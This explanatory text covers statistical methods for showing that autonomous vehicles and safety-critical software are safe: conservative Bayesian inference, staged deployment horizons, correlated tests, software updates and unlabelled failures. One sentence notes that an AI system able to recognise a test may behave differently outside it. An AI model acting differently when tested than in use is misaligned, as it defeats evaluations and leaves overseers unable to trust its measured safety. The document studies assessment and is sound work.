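A neural network that recognises pedestrians is implausible as a perfect system, because it approximates an unknown function from a finite set of examples, using imperfect sensors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, therefore assume that learned classifiers always have some probability of error. They cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. Salako and Zhao likewise set a "safe enough" target for driverless cars and treat perfection as plausible only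 for systems as simple as reactor protection.

A car can still be safer than its learned parts. Zhao and colleagues base their 90% prior confidence partly on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these subsystems by conventional methods. Such a subsystem could in principle be perfect even if the network it supervises makes mistakes every day.

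The strength of this argument depends on what information the subsystem needs. A limiter that keeps a delivery robot below walking pace needs little more than a reliable measurement of its speed. A monitor that brakes for pedestrians has to detect them, and if it relies on the same cameras as the network, it may miss the same people. Engineers could prove that the monitor's code matches its specification and still have no good reason to believe that it would catch every dangerous error. Updating the network can also change which errors the monitor has to catch.

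A system that is not perfect will probably fail eventually. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to records that include failures, but the assessor must then state a lower limit for the failure rate. They use 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst on a motorway. This limit has no effect on the result if there have been no failures. After a death, the worst prior places the acceptable cars at the limit instead of at ε. A death is extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is not acceptable.

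In the car example, the requirement of 69 million miles applies only if there have been no deaths. A single death raises it to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical method. The CBI figure depends heavily on the lower limit, and raising that limit to 10⁻¹² reduces the requirement to about 920 million. With 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would take 79 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with RAND's 5 billion.

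If an assessor's only belief is that a system may be perfect, one failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The failure proves that the system has a fault, and the assessor has stated no belief about how a faulty system behaves.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The main objection to CBI is that a, the prior probability that the system meets its target, needs evidence. CBI protects an assessor from the effects of unstated beliefs, but it takes the stated ones as given. If the company sets a at 0.9 but only half of such projects meet their target, the formula still gives a minimum confidence of 95% after 69 million miles, when the correct minimum is 68%.

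The record of earlier systems is one source of evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after extensive use. The assessor should then lower this figure to allow for doubts about the data. Simulated operation without failures could raise it again.

Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record of success justifies little confidence in the next system. If a development method has produced n systems and all of them met their requirement, a uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. Reaching 0.9 takes eight successes with no failures, and reaching 0.99 takes 98.

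Somebody must also establish that each earlier system was a success. Showing with 95% classical confidence, from driving alone, that one car design met the target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Eight designs would need 220 billion miles, and the resulting evidence would save only 200 million miles of further driving. The record of earlier cars therefore can't realistically justify a = 0.9 for this target. Large numbers of small, simple programs might provide a usable record for a safety subsystem, although Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building an electronic flight control system.

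Mathematical proof could provide stronger evidence, but a proof may contain a mistake, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. A proof also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Computers are now much better at finding and checking proofs, so mistakes in them are less of a concern, but it is still just as hard to tell whether the formal description matches the real world.

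An assessor can combine several kinds of evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini expect no dramatic gain. A good development record justifies only a moderately strong prior, and a long test without failures then improves on it only somewhat. The CBI theorem supports this. A prior confidence of 0.9 cuts the test distance for the car by a factor of four. For the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the same prior confidence in a much stricter target would reduce the test from 3 billion hours to about 750 million, still far too long. The test becomes short only when the prior confidence, a, is already close to the required confidence.

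Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini suggest two ways to estimate a probability of perfection for aircraft software. Researchers could ask certifiers how many of 100 programs that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw, or count how many such programs have never failed in service. Rushby and his colleagues acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses. Certifiers may overrate their own work, for instance, and a program that has not yet failed may still have a fault.

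Supporters of CBI reply that assessors can at least make such judgements carefully and openly. In structured elicitation, experts review the evidence and then answer questions designed to reduce bias, such as how surprised they would be by a particular failure. US regulators used this approach in NUREG-1150, a major study of reactor accident risks, for quantities that experiments and analysis could not settle. Salako and Muhammad say the aim is to make the judgement transparent and reproducible, and that the evidence need not lead to a single correct value of a. This is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but a panel can follow it correctly and still be overconfident.

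Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with every value of a that the experts consider defensible. When there are no failures, the guaranteed confidence always rises with a, so an assessor who can say only that a is at least 0.8 should use 0.8.

The analysis can also start from a fixed number of test miles and find the strongest claim they support. After 100 million miles without a death, an assessor with a = 0.9 can be 95% confident that the cars' death rate is at most 0.7 times the human rate. With a = 0.8, the bound is 1.4 times the human rate, and with a = 0.5, it is 2.7 times. If the experts cannot rule out a = 0.5, the regulator should plan for a death rate of up to 2.7 times the human rate.

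## Claiming safety for a limited future period

Even with strong evidence from before operation, a company needs tens of millions of miles without a death before it can claim that its cars are as safe as human drivers. It can hardly drive that far without deploying them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a cyclic dependency, because only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment.

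*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes that a company start by claiming a high probability of no accident over the next period of operation, which is a smaller claim than a very low accident rate for all time. The company might claim, for example, a 90% probability that the self-driving functions will cause no accident in the coming year. If the year passes safely, the longer record supports a claim about more operation.

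### Why a limited claim needs less evidence

A fleet that drives a million miles next year has a 95% chance of causing no deaths even if its death rate is 5.1 per 100 million miles, almost five times the rate for US human drivers in 2013. A claim that the fleet has a 95% chance of causing no deaths that year is therefore much easier to support than a claim that its death rate is as low as human drivers'.

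The company in the earlier example needed 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were as safe as human drivers. With the same prior belief, it needs only about 320,000 miles without a death to be 95% confident of no deaths in the next million miles. It needs fewer miles because this claim is weaker, since cars more dangerous than human drivers could easily drive a million miles without a death.

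### The future-period theorem

The calculation comes from Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). It is a form of conservative Bayesian inference in which the assessor states only the probability of perfection, P, which here means the prior probability that the system has no fault relevant to the accidents in question.

Suppose that the system has handled T independent demands without an accident, and the claim covers r times as many future demands. A system with no relevant fault will survive them all. A faulty system that fails with probability q on each demand had a probability x = (1 − q)^T of surviving the past demands. Its probability of surviving both past and future demands is x^(1+r). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of surviving the future demands, given the past record, is

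[P + (1 − P)x^(1+r)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The assessor doesn't know q and may think many values possible. Because the curve x^(1+r) bends upwards, the average of x^(1+r) over several possible faults is at least the average x raised to the same power. Spreading belief over several faults therefore cannot lower the result, so the worst case is a single value of x. The guaranteed probability of no accident is the lowest value of the formula for any x between 0 and 1.

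The worst x satisfies (1 + r)x^r + r[(1 − P)/P]x^(1+r) = 1, and the minimum is (1 + r)x^r. For P = 0.9 and r = 5, x is about 0.69 and the minimum is 0.94.

For example, a self-driving truck in a mine has completed 1,000 trips without an accident, and an assessor was 90% confident beforehand that it had no relevant fault. The probability of no accident in the next 5,000 trips depends on how often a faulty truck would crash:

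| A faulty truck crashes once in | Its chance of completing the first 1,000 trips | Overall probability of no accident in the next 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 430 trips | 10% | 0.989 |
| 1,440 trips | 50% | 0.949 |
| 2,700 trips | 69% | 0.940 |
| 9,500 trips | 90% | 0.963 |
| 99,500 trips | 99% | 0.995 |

A fault that causes frequent crashes would probably have been noticed already, and a very rare one will probably not cause a crash in the next 5,000 trips. The worst fault is rare enough to have gone unnoticed in 1,000 trips but likely to cause a crash in the next 5,000.

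The result depends only on P and the ratio r, so 1,000 trips support a claim about the next 5,000 as strongly as a million trips support one about the next five million. If the future period is as long as the past one, the probability of no accident is at least 97% when P = 0.9 and at least 83% when P = 0.5, compared with 50% when there is almost no prior knowledge.

Even a weak prior belief can support a claim about a very short period. In the 2021 slides *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini considers a car type that has driven 6.5 million miles without a death and will drive another 65,000. Strigini states that a prior confidence of only 10% gives 99.9% confidence of no deaths in the additional 65,000 miles. The formula gives 98.9%, so the guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a death is 1.1%, rather than the 0.1% the slides imply.

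### The confidence horizon

A decision maker usually chooses the required probability first and then asks how much operation it allows. Bishop and colleagues call the answer the *confidence horizon*. It is k times the past operation, where k is the largest r that still meets the requirement. Their table gives the prior probability P needed for each k:

| k | P for 90% probability of no accident | P for 95% | P for 99% |
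|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The horizon is very sensitive to P when P is close to the required probability. For a 95% requirement, k is about 3.1 when P = 0.90 and about 9.3 when P = 0.93. This small increase in P triples the amount of operation allowed, yet few experts could justify being 93% rather than 90% confident that a system has no relevant fault.

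Showing that risk is below a strict limit also requires a lot of past operation, even when the future period is short. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The company claims that the chance of unacceptable harm over the next three months, including any updates, is less than 1 in 10,000. With P = 0.9, the theorem would require almost 400 times as much harmless past use as the company plans for those months. The agent's capabilities may also grow during the three months, in which case its record would come from a less capable agent.

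### What happens when the fleet grows

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a larger fleet reaches the end of it sooner. With k = 5 and a fixed fleet, two safe months support a claim about the next ten. After five safe years, the horizon covers the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life.

Now suppose that a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and all vehicles drive the same distance each month. The size of the fleet is proportional to the time t since production began, so its total operation is proportional to t². The horizon h ends when total operation reaches k + 1 times its present level:

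(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

For k = 5, h is about 1.45t. One year of safe operation therefore supports a claim of safety for about another year and a half, regardless of how many vehicles the factory makes each month. For k = 10, the multiple is 2.32, which corrects the 3.58 in the first version of the paper, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021).

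A fleet can also grow exponentially. In Strigini's example, one safe vehicle-year supports five more, and the resulting six support another 30. If the fleet doubles every year, its total operation eventually grows sixfold every 2.6 years, so the horizon stops lengthening. The table compares the three cases for k = 5:

| Safe years so far | Horizon with a fixed fleet | Horizon with constant production | Horizon with a fleet that doubles every year |
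|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 25 years | 7.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 50 years | 14.5 years | 2.6 years |

A sudden rise in production shortens the horizon. After five years of constant production, the horizon is 7.2 years. It drops to 5.8 years if production then doubles, or to 4.5 years if production quadruples. After a quadrupling, it takes three more safe years to return to 7.2. A company that plans such an increase should allow for it in advance, because a claim based on the old production rate would cover too long a period.

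The drop can be much larger when a pilot fleet goes into mass production. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate for two years, and then a factory starts adding ten a month. This growth cuts the horizon to about ten months, from the ten years it would be if the fleet stayed at five vehicles. If the company instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and then ten a month, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

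### Staged deployment as a decision rule

These calculations give a company or regulator a rule for expanding a fleet:

1. Choose the kind of accident that matters and the required probability of avoiding it.
2. Use the evidence from before operation to justify a value of P, and find k.
3. Multiply the accident-free operation so far by k.
4. Approve a fleet plan only if its total operation before the next review stays within that amount.
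5. At the review, repeat the calculation with the longer record. If there has been an accident, stop expanding and reassess the system.

Bishop and colleagues illustrate this with test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month. The decision maker is 80% confident that the accident rate is no more than one per 100 million km, and requires a 90% probability of no accident during the tests. This gives a k of 3.

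| Stage | Vehicle-months so far | Vehicle-months the rule allows next | Cars used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Month 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Month 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| After month 3 | 13 | 39 | 9, for up to 4.3 months |

The rule does not justify the first month. With no past operation, the theorem guarantees only an 80% probability of no accident, below the required 90%. The same problem arises whenever P is lower than the required probability. Bishop and colleagues assume that nobody would start even small-scale operation without strong confidence that a short period would be safe. That confidence has to come from evidence that P does not capture, such as reason to believe that even a faulty car would rarely crash. A safety driver could make the first month safer, but the operating record would then be evidence about the car and driver together.

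Each stage must also resemble the previous ones. If the company moves its cars to a new area, their old record is weaker evidence of safety there. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area replace only about 120 in the new one, even though the new area has fewer adverse scenarios.

### After the first accident

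Because this claim rests only on a belief in perfection, a single accident caused by a design fault reduces the guaranteed probability to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product reputed to have no design faults has an accident that one may have caused, the normal reaction is to withdraw it and look for the fault. Engineers can then repair the product and make a new case for it, or show that the accident had another cause or that the fault causes accidents rarely enough to be acceptable.

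Losing the claim after an accident is reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million km, an accident within the first 100,000 km would have had at most a 0.1% chance of happening. It is less reasonable for a large fleet. A fleet that exactly meets the target has about a 10% chance of an accident within its first 10 million km, and about a 50% chance within 70 million. A successful manufacturer would therefore eventually lose its claim even if its cars were as safe as required. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method is inadequate at this stage. Much later, the fleet will have had enough accidents to estimate the rate with ordinary statistics.

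An assessor can keep some guaranteed confidence after an accident only if they stated beforehand how bad a faulty system is likely to be. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* shows that the guarantee is limited even then. After a failure, the guaranteed probability of surviving the next 10,000 demands cannot exceed 90.5% if the highest bound the assessor stated on the probability of failure on demand is one in 100,000, or about 0.005% if that bound is one in 1,000.

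The company may want to repair the fault and start counting again from zero. This discards the failure along with the earlier successes, so it can be less cautious than it seems. In the earlier example with a uniform prior, the software needed 4,602 successful demands. If it fails once and the assessor assumes that the repair changed nothing, the total rises to 9,229. Restarting the count after an early failure would therefore roughly halve the remaining test.

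### When a fault-free system is implausible

The simplest form of the theorem suits a self-driving mine truck or factory crane, whose safety monitor may be simple enough to have no relevant fault. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace the belief that there is no such fault with "effective fault-freeness", meaning confidence that the pfd is below some very low bound. In the test-car example, the bound was one accident per 100 million km. Over the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million km, the chance of an accident at that rate is only about 1%, so treating the pfd as zero makes little difference.

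The approximation fails as the fleet grows because, under the stated belief, the true rate could be as high as the bound. At one accident per 100 million km, the probability of no accident falls to 90% after 10.5 million km. A fleet of 1,000 cars would drive that far in about a month, so its horizon could never exceed about a month, however long its safe record.

Bishop and colleagues recognise this limit. They suggest that manufacturers continue simulation and verification during deployment to justify a lower bound or greater confidence in it. A bound ten times lower would extend the maximum horizon tenfold. But a company that doubles its fleet every year would need to halve the bound every year just to keep the same horizon, and it is unclear how it could keep finding the evidence to do so.

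### Why a chain of short claims is not a lifetime claim

A regulator may approve a system's operation one stage at a time, each with a 95% probability of no accident. The risks are linked because every stage involves the same system, which either has a relevant fault or does not. If P, the probability that it has no such fault, is 0.92, the chance of an accident at any time in the system's life is at most 8%, however many stages are approved. If the risks were independent, the chance of completing 14 stages without an accident would be below 50%.

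This limit depends entirely on the prior belief that the system has no fault. A fleet with even a tiny accident rate will almost certainly have an accident if it drives far enough. Each short-term claim can then be correct when the company makes it, even though the probability of an accident-free lifetime is close to zero.

Bishop and colleagues do not claim a lifetime guarantee for cars on public roads. They argue that their more modest goal makes the claim easier to scrutinise. But for a fleet with a limited life, the period covered by the claim can eventually include all remaining operation. In their mass-production example, the factory stops after year 16 and each vehicle retires at 25. They say the fleet reaches 95% confidence in all future operation early in its life. By their figures, this takes about 13 years, by which time the factory has built roughly three-quarters of the vehicles.

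### Who bears the early risk

The people most at risk from the first stages of deployment include pedestrians and other drivers, who may gain nothing from the new vehicles. Strigini says that staged deployment limits the risk to the public, while the vendor still faces recalls or a ban if the system turns out to be unsafe. According to the slides, the public may also dislike having risk transferred to them. Staged deployment exposes them to both a low probability of accidents and uncertainty about that probability. Strigini (2023) suggests that people may accept the first but feel uneasy about the second.

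*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment and sets 16 conditions for it. Staged deployment can meet several of them, including gradual expansion, monitoring and willingness to stop. The framework calls for approval by a democratically legitimate body rather than informed consent from every individual, because it may be impossible to identify everyone affected and each of them would have a veto. It also calls for a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. People should also be able to withdraw from the experiment, which a pedestrian could do only by avoiding the streets where the cars drive.

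The theorem cannot settle these questions, but a public authority can use the theorem to see how much risk it is being asked to approve. That information is incomplete, because the claim covers only whether an accident will happen, not how many. If thousands of cars have the same fault, several may crash before the company can stop them. Bishop and colleagues say that a decision maker who cares about the number of accidents would need an extended model.

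Another argument for early deployment is ethical. Strigini cites an estimate by Kalra and Groves that soon introducing cars that cut deaths by 10% would save more lives over 30 years than waiting for cars that cut them by 90%. This would be a strong reason to accept some early risk if the first cars were 10% safer than human drivers. But a company that has shown only a 95% chance of no deaths in the next million miles has not ruled out a death rate several times the human one.

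## When past trials are evidence about future operation

The calculations so far treat past trials as a random sample of future operation. This is valid only if future conditions match past ones, outcomes are independent, the system stays the same, and the record contains every failure. Real records rarely meet all four assumptions, and some violations are much easier to correct than others.

### Matching conditions

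A system's *operational profile* is how often different conditions and inputs occur in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client who wants to run a SIL 3 safety function on an existing operating system. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, and SIL 3 requires only 46 million such hours at 99% confidence.

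But those hours come from other uses. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything it has received since it started and on when it received it, so Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence from start-up to shut-down as a single input. The same sequence hardly ever occurs twice. They conclude that the old hours count as evidence only if exactly the same set of sequences will occur in the new use, and they can't see how anyone could show that.

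This is stricter than the mathematics requires. Past inputs can be good evidence about future ones if both come from the same probability distribution, just as a pollster can predict an election without interviewing most of the voters. Even this weaker condition is difficult to establish, because a single unusual input can matter. For example, some programs have a maintenance mode in which they don't perform their safety function, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. The operating history usually doesn't include this mode. If the new use occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail, even if every other input matches the history.

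The relevant condition may also be one that nobody thought to record. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Similarly, an AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

IEC 61508, the standard that defines the SILs, accepts operating experience only from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think it reasonable to object that this is too strict. Small changes can make a system far less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, although it is hard to work out how much less weight it should carry.

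If only the mix of conditions changes, the correction is simple, because the overall pfd is the average of the pfds for each type of demand, weighted by how often each type occurs. Suppose the example brake fails on 0.5% of demands by day and 3% at night. Its pfd is 1% if 20% of demands come at night, and 1.75% if half do.

When the record contains no failures, the assessor must allow for the possibility that all the risk lies in the type of demand that the record covers least well. For example, a system might have handled 1,000 demands without a failure, 800 by day and 200 at night. If the future mix is the same, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.3%. If half of future demands come at night, the bound rises to about 0.75%, because the 200 night-time demands can only bound the night-time pfd at about 1.5%. A record of just 400 failure-free demands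 in the future mix would give the same overall bound.

The general rule is to divide the number of past demands of each type by that type's share of future demands, and take the smallest result. If 5% of future demands come in snow and the record contains none, the result is zero, and the record can't rule out a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 5%.

Testers can use the same formula to bound the pfd in service by making the tests harder than real use. If the tests contain more of the demand types that cause failures, the pfd in testing is at least as high as in service, so an upper bound from the tests also holds in service. Salako and colleagues point out that this may fail if the test generator changes the demands within each type, or if the testers are mistaken about which types are hard. If the testers choose the hard types from experience with other systems, they can claim only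 that, on average, systems like this one do better in service than in the tests.

### Correlated trials

Failures often come in clusters. A car that misses one pedestrian in fog will probably miss the next one in the same fog, and a program with corrupted memory may keep failing until somebody restarts it. Clustering makes long runs of success more likely even for a bad system, so ignoring it when judging a system by its past trials can make the system look safer than it is. Ignoring it in the earlier conversion from inputs to missions was an error on the safe side.

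Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe clustering with two numbers, the pfd x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. Demands are independent if λ equals x. The probability of n demands without a failure is

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n−1)

Under independence, 299 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the pfd is below 1%. For a brake with a pfd of exactly 1%, the chance of passing that test depends heavily on λ:

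| Probability that another failure follows a failure (λ) | Average run of failures | Chance of 299 demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 96% |

When one run of a system can affect the next, engineers can often avoid the problem by choosing a larger unit as the trial. Some reactor protection systems return to the same initial state after each demand, so each demand is a fresh trial. For a program that resets itself periodically, Ladkin and Littlewood count everything between two resets as one trial. Engineers must verify that the reset is complete. The Linux kernel, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers, so one run can affect the next.

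Grouping demands into larger trials also leaves fewer trials. If the 299 demands came from 30 trips and only the trips are independent, the record shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 9.5% of trips contain a failure.

Some engineers, including Daniels and Tudor, reject this approach entirely for software. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that Daniels and Tudor's examples don't meet the conditions for treating executions as independent trials with a constant failure probability. This reply defends the mathematics but leaves open how many real programs meet those conditions.

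An assessor who isn't sure about independence can include the doubt in the prior. In their other paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao consider a system that has passed 100,000 tests without a failure. The assessor was about 70% confident beforehand that its pfd was at most one in 100,000. If the tests are certainly independent, conservative Bayesian inference gives 99% confidence in a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the outcomes are positively correlated, they report that the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. (Their formula seems to give 0.26 for that much doubt, and 0.1 for a doubt of 0.29%.)

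The change is abrupt, since a doubt of 0.25% raises the bound only to 8 × 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, a correlated system either passes every test or fails every test, so a longer test cannot rule it out. But a system that only just meets its target has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests. Passing them all therefore raises a prior doubt of 0.26% to 1%, and the assessor can no longer be 99% confident in any small bound. Further successes increase the doubt, and the guaranteed confidence eventually falls towards zero.

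That doesn't happen if the system might have no faults. With a 70% probability of perfection and the same 0.35% doubt, confidence in a bound of one in 10,000 levels off at 99.5%. An isolated failure can also help in the long run, because it rules out a system that always succeeds or always fails. However, recovering from the failure takes a lot of testing.

The worst case in this model is an all-or-nothing system. Once it has succeeded, it will keep succeeding, so it is harmless as long as nothing changes. It becomes dangerous if someone installs it again or uses it in new conditions, or if it passed only because the test generator never produced a difficult input. Salako and Zhao mention faulty test generators and checking programs that miss wrong answers. If an assessor can rule out such faults by inspecting the test equipment, doing so will probably help more than running another 100,000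 tests.

### When the system changes

A software update replaces the system that produced the record. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and its maker updates the software every six weeks. No version drives more than 12 million miles, so none reaches the 69 million that the company in the earlier example needed, even if there is never a death.

The old miles can still count if the assessor has reason to think that the new version is no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends the car example to this case, and to a company that moves its cars to a new city. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version then needs this many of its own for the same claim:

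| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

(The paper gives the last figure as about 170 million, apparently from a graph.)

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did because the assessor began with a direct belief that the old version met its target, but has only an indirect belief about the new one. An assessor who could directly justify the same 90% confidence in the new version could ignore the old record and require 69 million miles.

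Past a certain point, more safe driving by the old version counts against the new one. With 99% confidence that the new version is no worse, about 93 million safe miles by the old version are enough to approve the new one without further driving, and so are 10 billion. But after 20 billion, the new version would need 59 million miles of its own. This is because the worst-case prior includes a small chance that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is unacceptable, and an extremely long safe record makes that combination more plausible.

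Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace this result to how the assessor states the belief. The assessor may know only that a system from a better development process is usually safer than one from an older process, so an exceptionally good old system could easily be safer than its replacement. A stronger belief, which they call *unconditional improvement*, is that the new version is no worse with probability φ, whatever the old version's true pfd. This is reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent safety monitor to the old system, so that the new one fails dangerously only where the old one would also have failed.

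Under unconditional improvement, additional safe operation by the old version never reduces confidence in the new one. As the old record grows, the guaranteed confidence in the new version approaches φ, which then serves as the prior confidence in the earlier formula. If φ is 0.99, a very long record justifies almost 99% confidence before the new version has driven at all. If φ is 0.8, the new version needs 144 million miles of its own to reach 95%, even after such a record.

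The value of φ should reflect how often changes that engineers verified as improvements turned out to reduce safety. A monitor that can brake the car may brake needlessly, so the argument for adding one applies only to dangers the car would otherwise have missed.

Retraining a neural network is a harder case, even if it clearly improves the network. Suppose a driving program makes ten dangerous errors per million miles and a separate monitor catches nine of them. Retraining cuts the errors to five, but the monitor catches only three of those. The number of dangerous errors that get past the monitor has doubled from one to two per million miles, even though the program makes half as many.

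### Missing and unlabelled failures

The formulas count all failures, whether or not anyone noticed them. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require perfect detection, even of failures hidden by other failures. For instance, if an automatic brake misses an obstacle but the driver swerves in time, the crash data won't show the brake's failure. If the record captures only half of all failures, 1,000 demands without a recorded failure provide only as much evidence as 500 would with perfect detection. To make this correction, the assessor must know what fraction of failures goes unnoticed, which can't be estimated from a record without failures.

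Even a complete list of failures may not record what kind each one was. Salako and Muhammad examine a safety monitor that allows or overrides each manoeuvre a driverless car plans. It fails by overriding a safe manoeuvre (a false positive) or allowing a dangerous one (a false negative). Telling the two apart can take considerable work. Later sensor data may show whether the monitor was right to allow a manoeuvre, but when it overrides one, nobody sees what would otherwise have happened, so analysts have to reconstruct it in simulation.

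Let P and Q be the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative on one decision. The assessor wants to show that P + Q is small. If the monitor makes n decisions with k₁ false positives and k₂ false negatives, the likelihood of the record is

P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂)

If the record shows only that there were k failures, the likelihood is

(P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k)

The prior belief is the same as in the car example, but with decisions instead of miles. The assessor is 90% confident that P + Q meets the target and wants 95% confidence in a weaker bound. As in the earlier calculation with failures, the assessor also sets a tiny lower limit, here either on P + Q or on each of P and Q separately.

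If there are no failures, the required number of decisions is the same in every case. Knowing the types changes nothing, because there are no types to know. Now suppose that the monitor makes 900 billion decisions correctly and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence in the same bound, it needs roughly this many further successes:

| Assessor's belief | Type of failure unknown | Type of failure known |
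|---|---|---|
| The total has a lower limit | 9 billion | Infinitely many |
| Each type has a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 billion | 10 trillion |

The infinity arises because a lower limit on the total doesn't rule out that acceptable monitors make only false negatives. If the failure was a false positive, then in this worst case it proves that the monitor is unacceptable, and no number of later successes can change that. If the assessor knows only that the monitor failed, and not how, an acceptable monitor could have produced the failure, so later successes can restore confidence.

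If each type has a lower limit, an acceptable monitor could have produced either failure, though perhaps with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁵. Recovery is then possible but may be very slow. The table shows a thousandfold gap because 900 billion successes support a bound just above the target. The weaker bound in the car example takes 69 million successes to support. With one failure, the total rises to about 1.5 billion if the failure's type is unknown and 1.6 billion if it is known.

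Coarse data can make a system look safer than detailed data would, even when the assessor uses a method designed to be conservative. When the data don't record whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative, the confidence calculated from any single prior is a weighted average of the confidences for each possible combination of failure types. The lowest confidence across priors therefore can't be below the lowest across both priors and combinations, and may be far above it. Salako and Muhammad correct for this by repeating the calculation for every combination that could have occurred and reporting the lowest result. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. Salako and Muhammad also point to a similar problem in work by Popov, where a conservative analysis that ignored a car's different operating modes sometimes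 gave more optimistic results than one that included them.

The guaranteed confidence falls to zero whichever type the failure turns out to be, because a different prior gives the minimum in each case. A single assessor's confidence could not fall in both cases, since the confidence before learning the type is an average of the two. The infinite requirement therefore suggests that the stated belief was too weak, rather than that the monitor is dangerous. An assessor can avoid it by setting a separate limit for each type before operation begins, based on the error rates of comparable systems. This still assumes that the labels are correct, which is doubtful when they depend on simulating what would have happened.

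### Getting more from each trial

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so testers try to concentrate on the difficult ones. In *scenario-based testing*, they choose traffic situations, such as a car cutting in or a child running into the road, and test the vehicle in each, often in simulation. To estimate from the results how often the vehicle will fail in real traffic, they also need to know how often each situation occurs.

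*Importance sampling* uses that information. The testers draw rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then multiply each result by the ratio of the situation's real frequency to its frequency in the test. Suppose one demand in 10,000 is a sharp cut-in, and a car fails on 10% of these and on nothing else, so its true pfd is one in 100,000. If half of 1,000 test runs are cut-ins, about 50 will fail. Each failure counts for 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which equals the true pfd. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, and ordinary random sampling would need more than 5 million runs to match it.

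Salako and Muhammad cite uses of importance sampling for lane changes in 2017 and for complete driving systems in 2018. How much the method helps depends on how well the testers know which demands are dangerous. If the car also has a fault that makes it fail on one ordinary demand in 1,000, the 500 ordinary runs have a 61% chance of missing it, in which case the true pfd is about 100 times the estimate. Errors in the assumed frequencies also affect the estimate proportionally, so if cut-ins are three times as common as the testers assumed, the estimate is a third of the true value.

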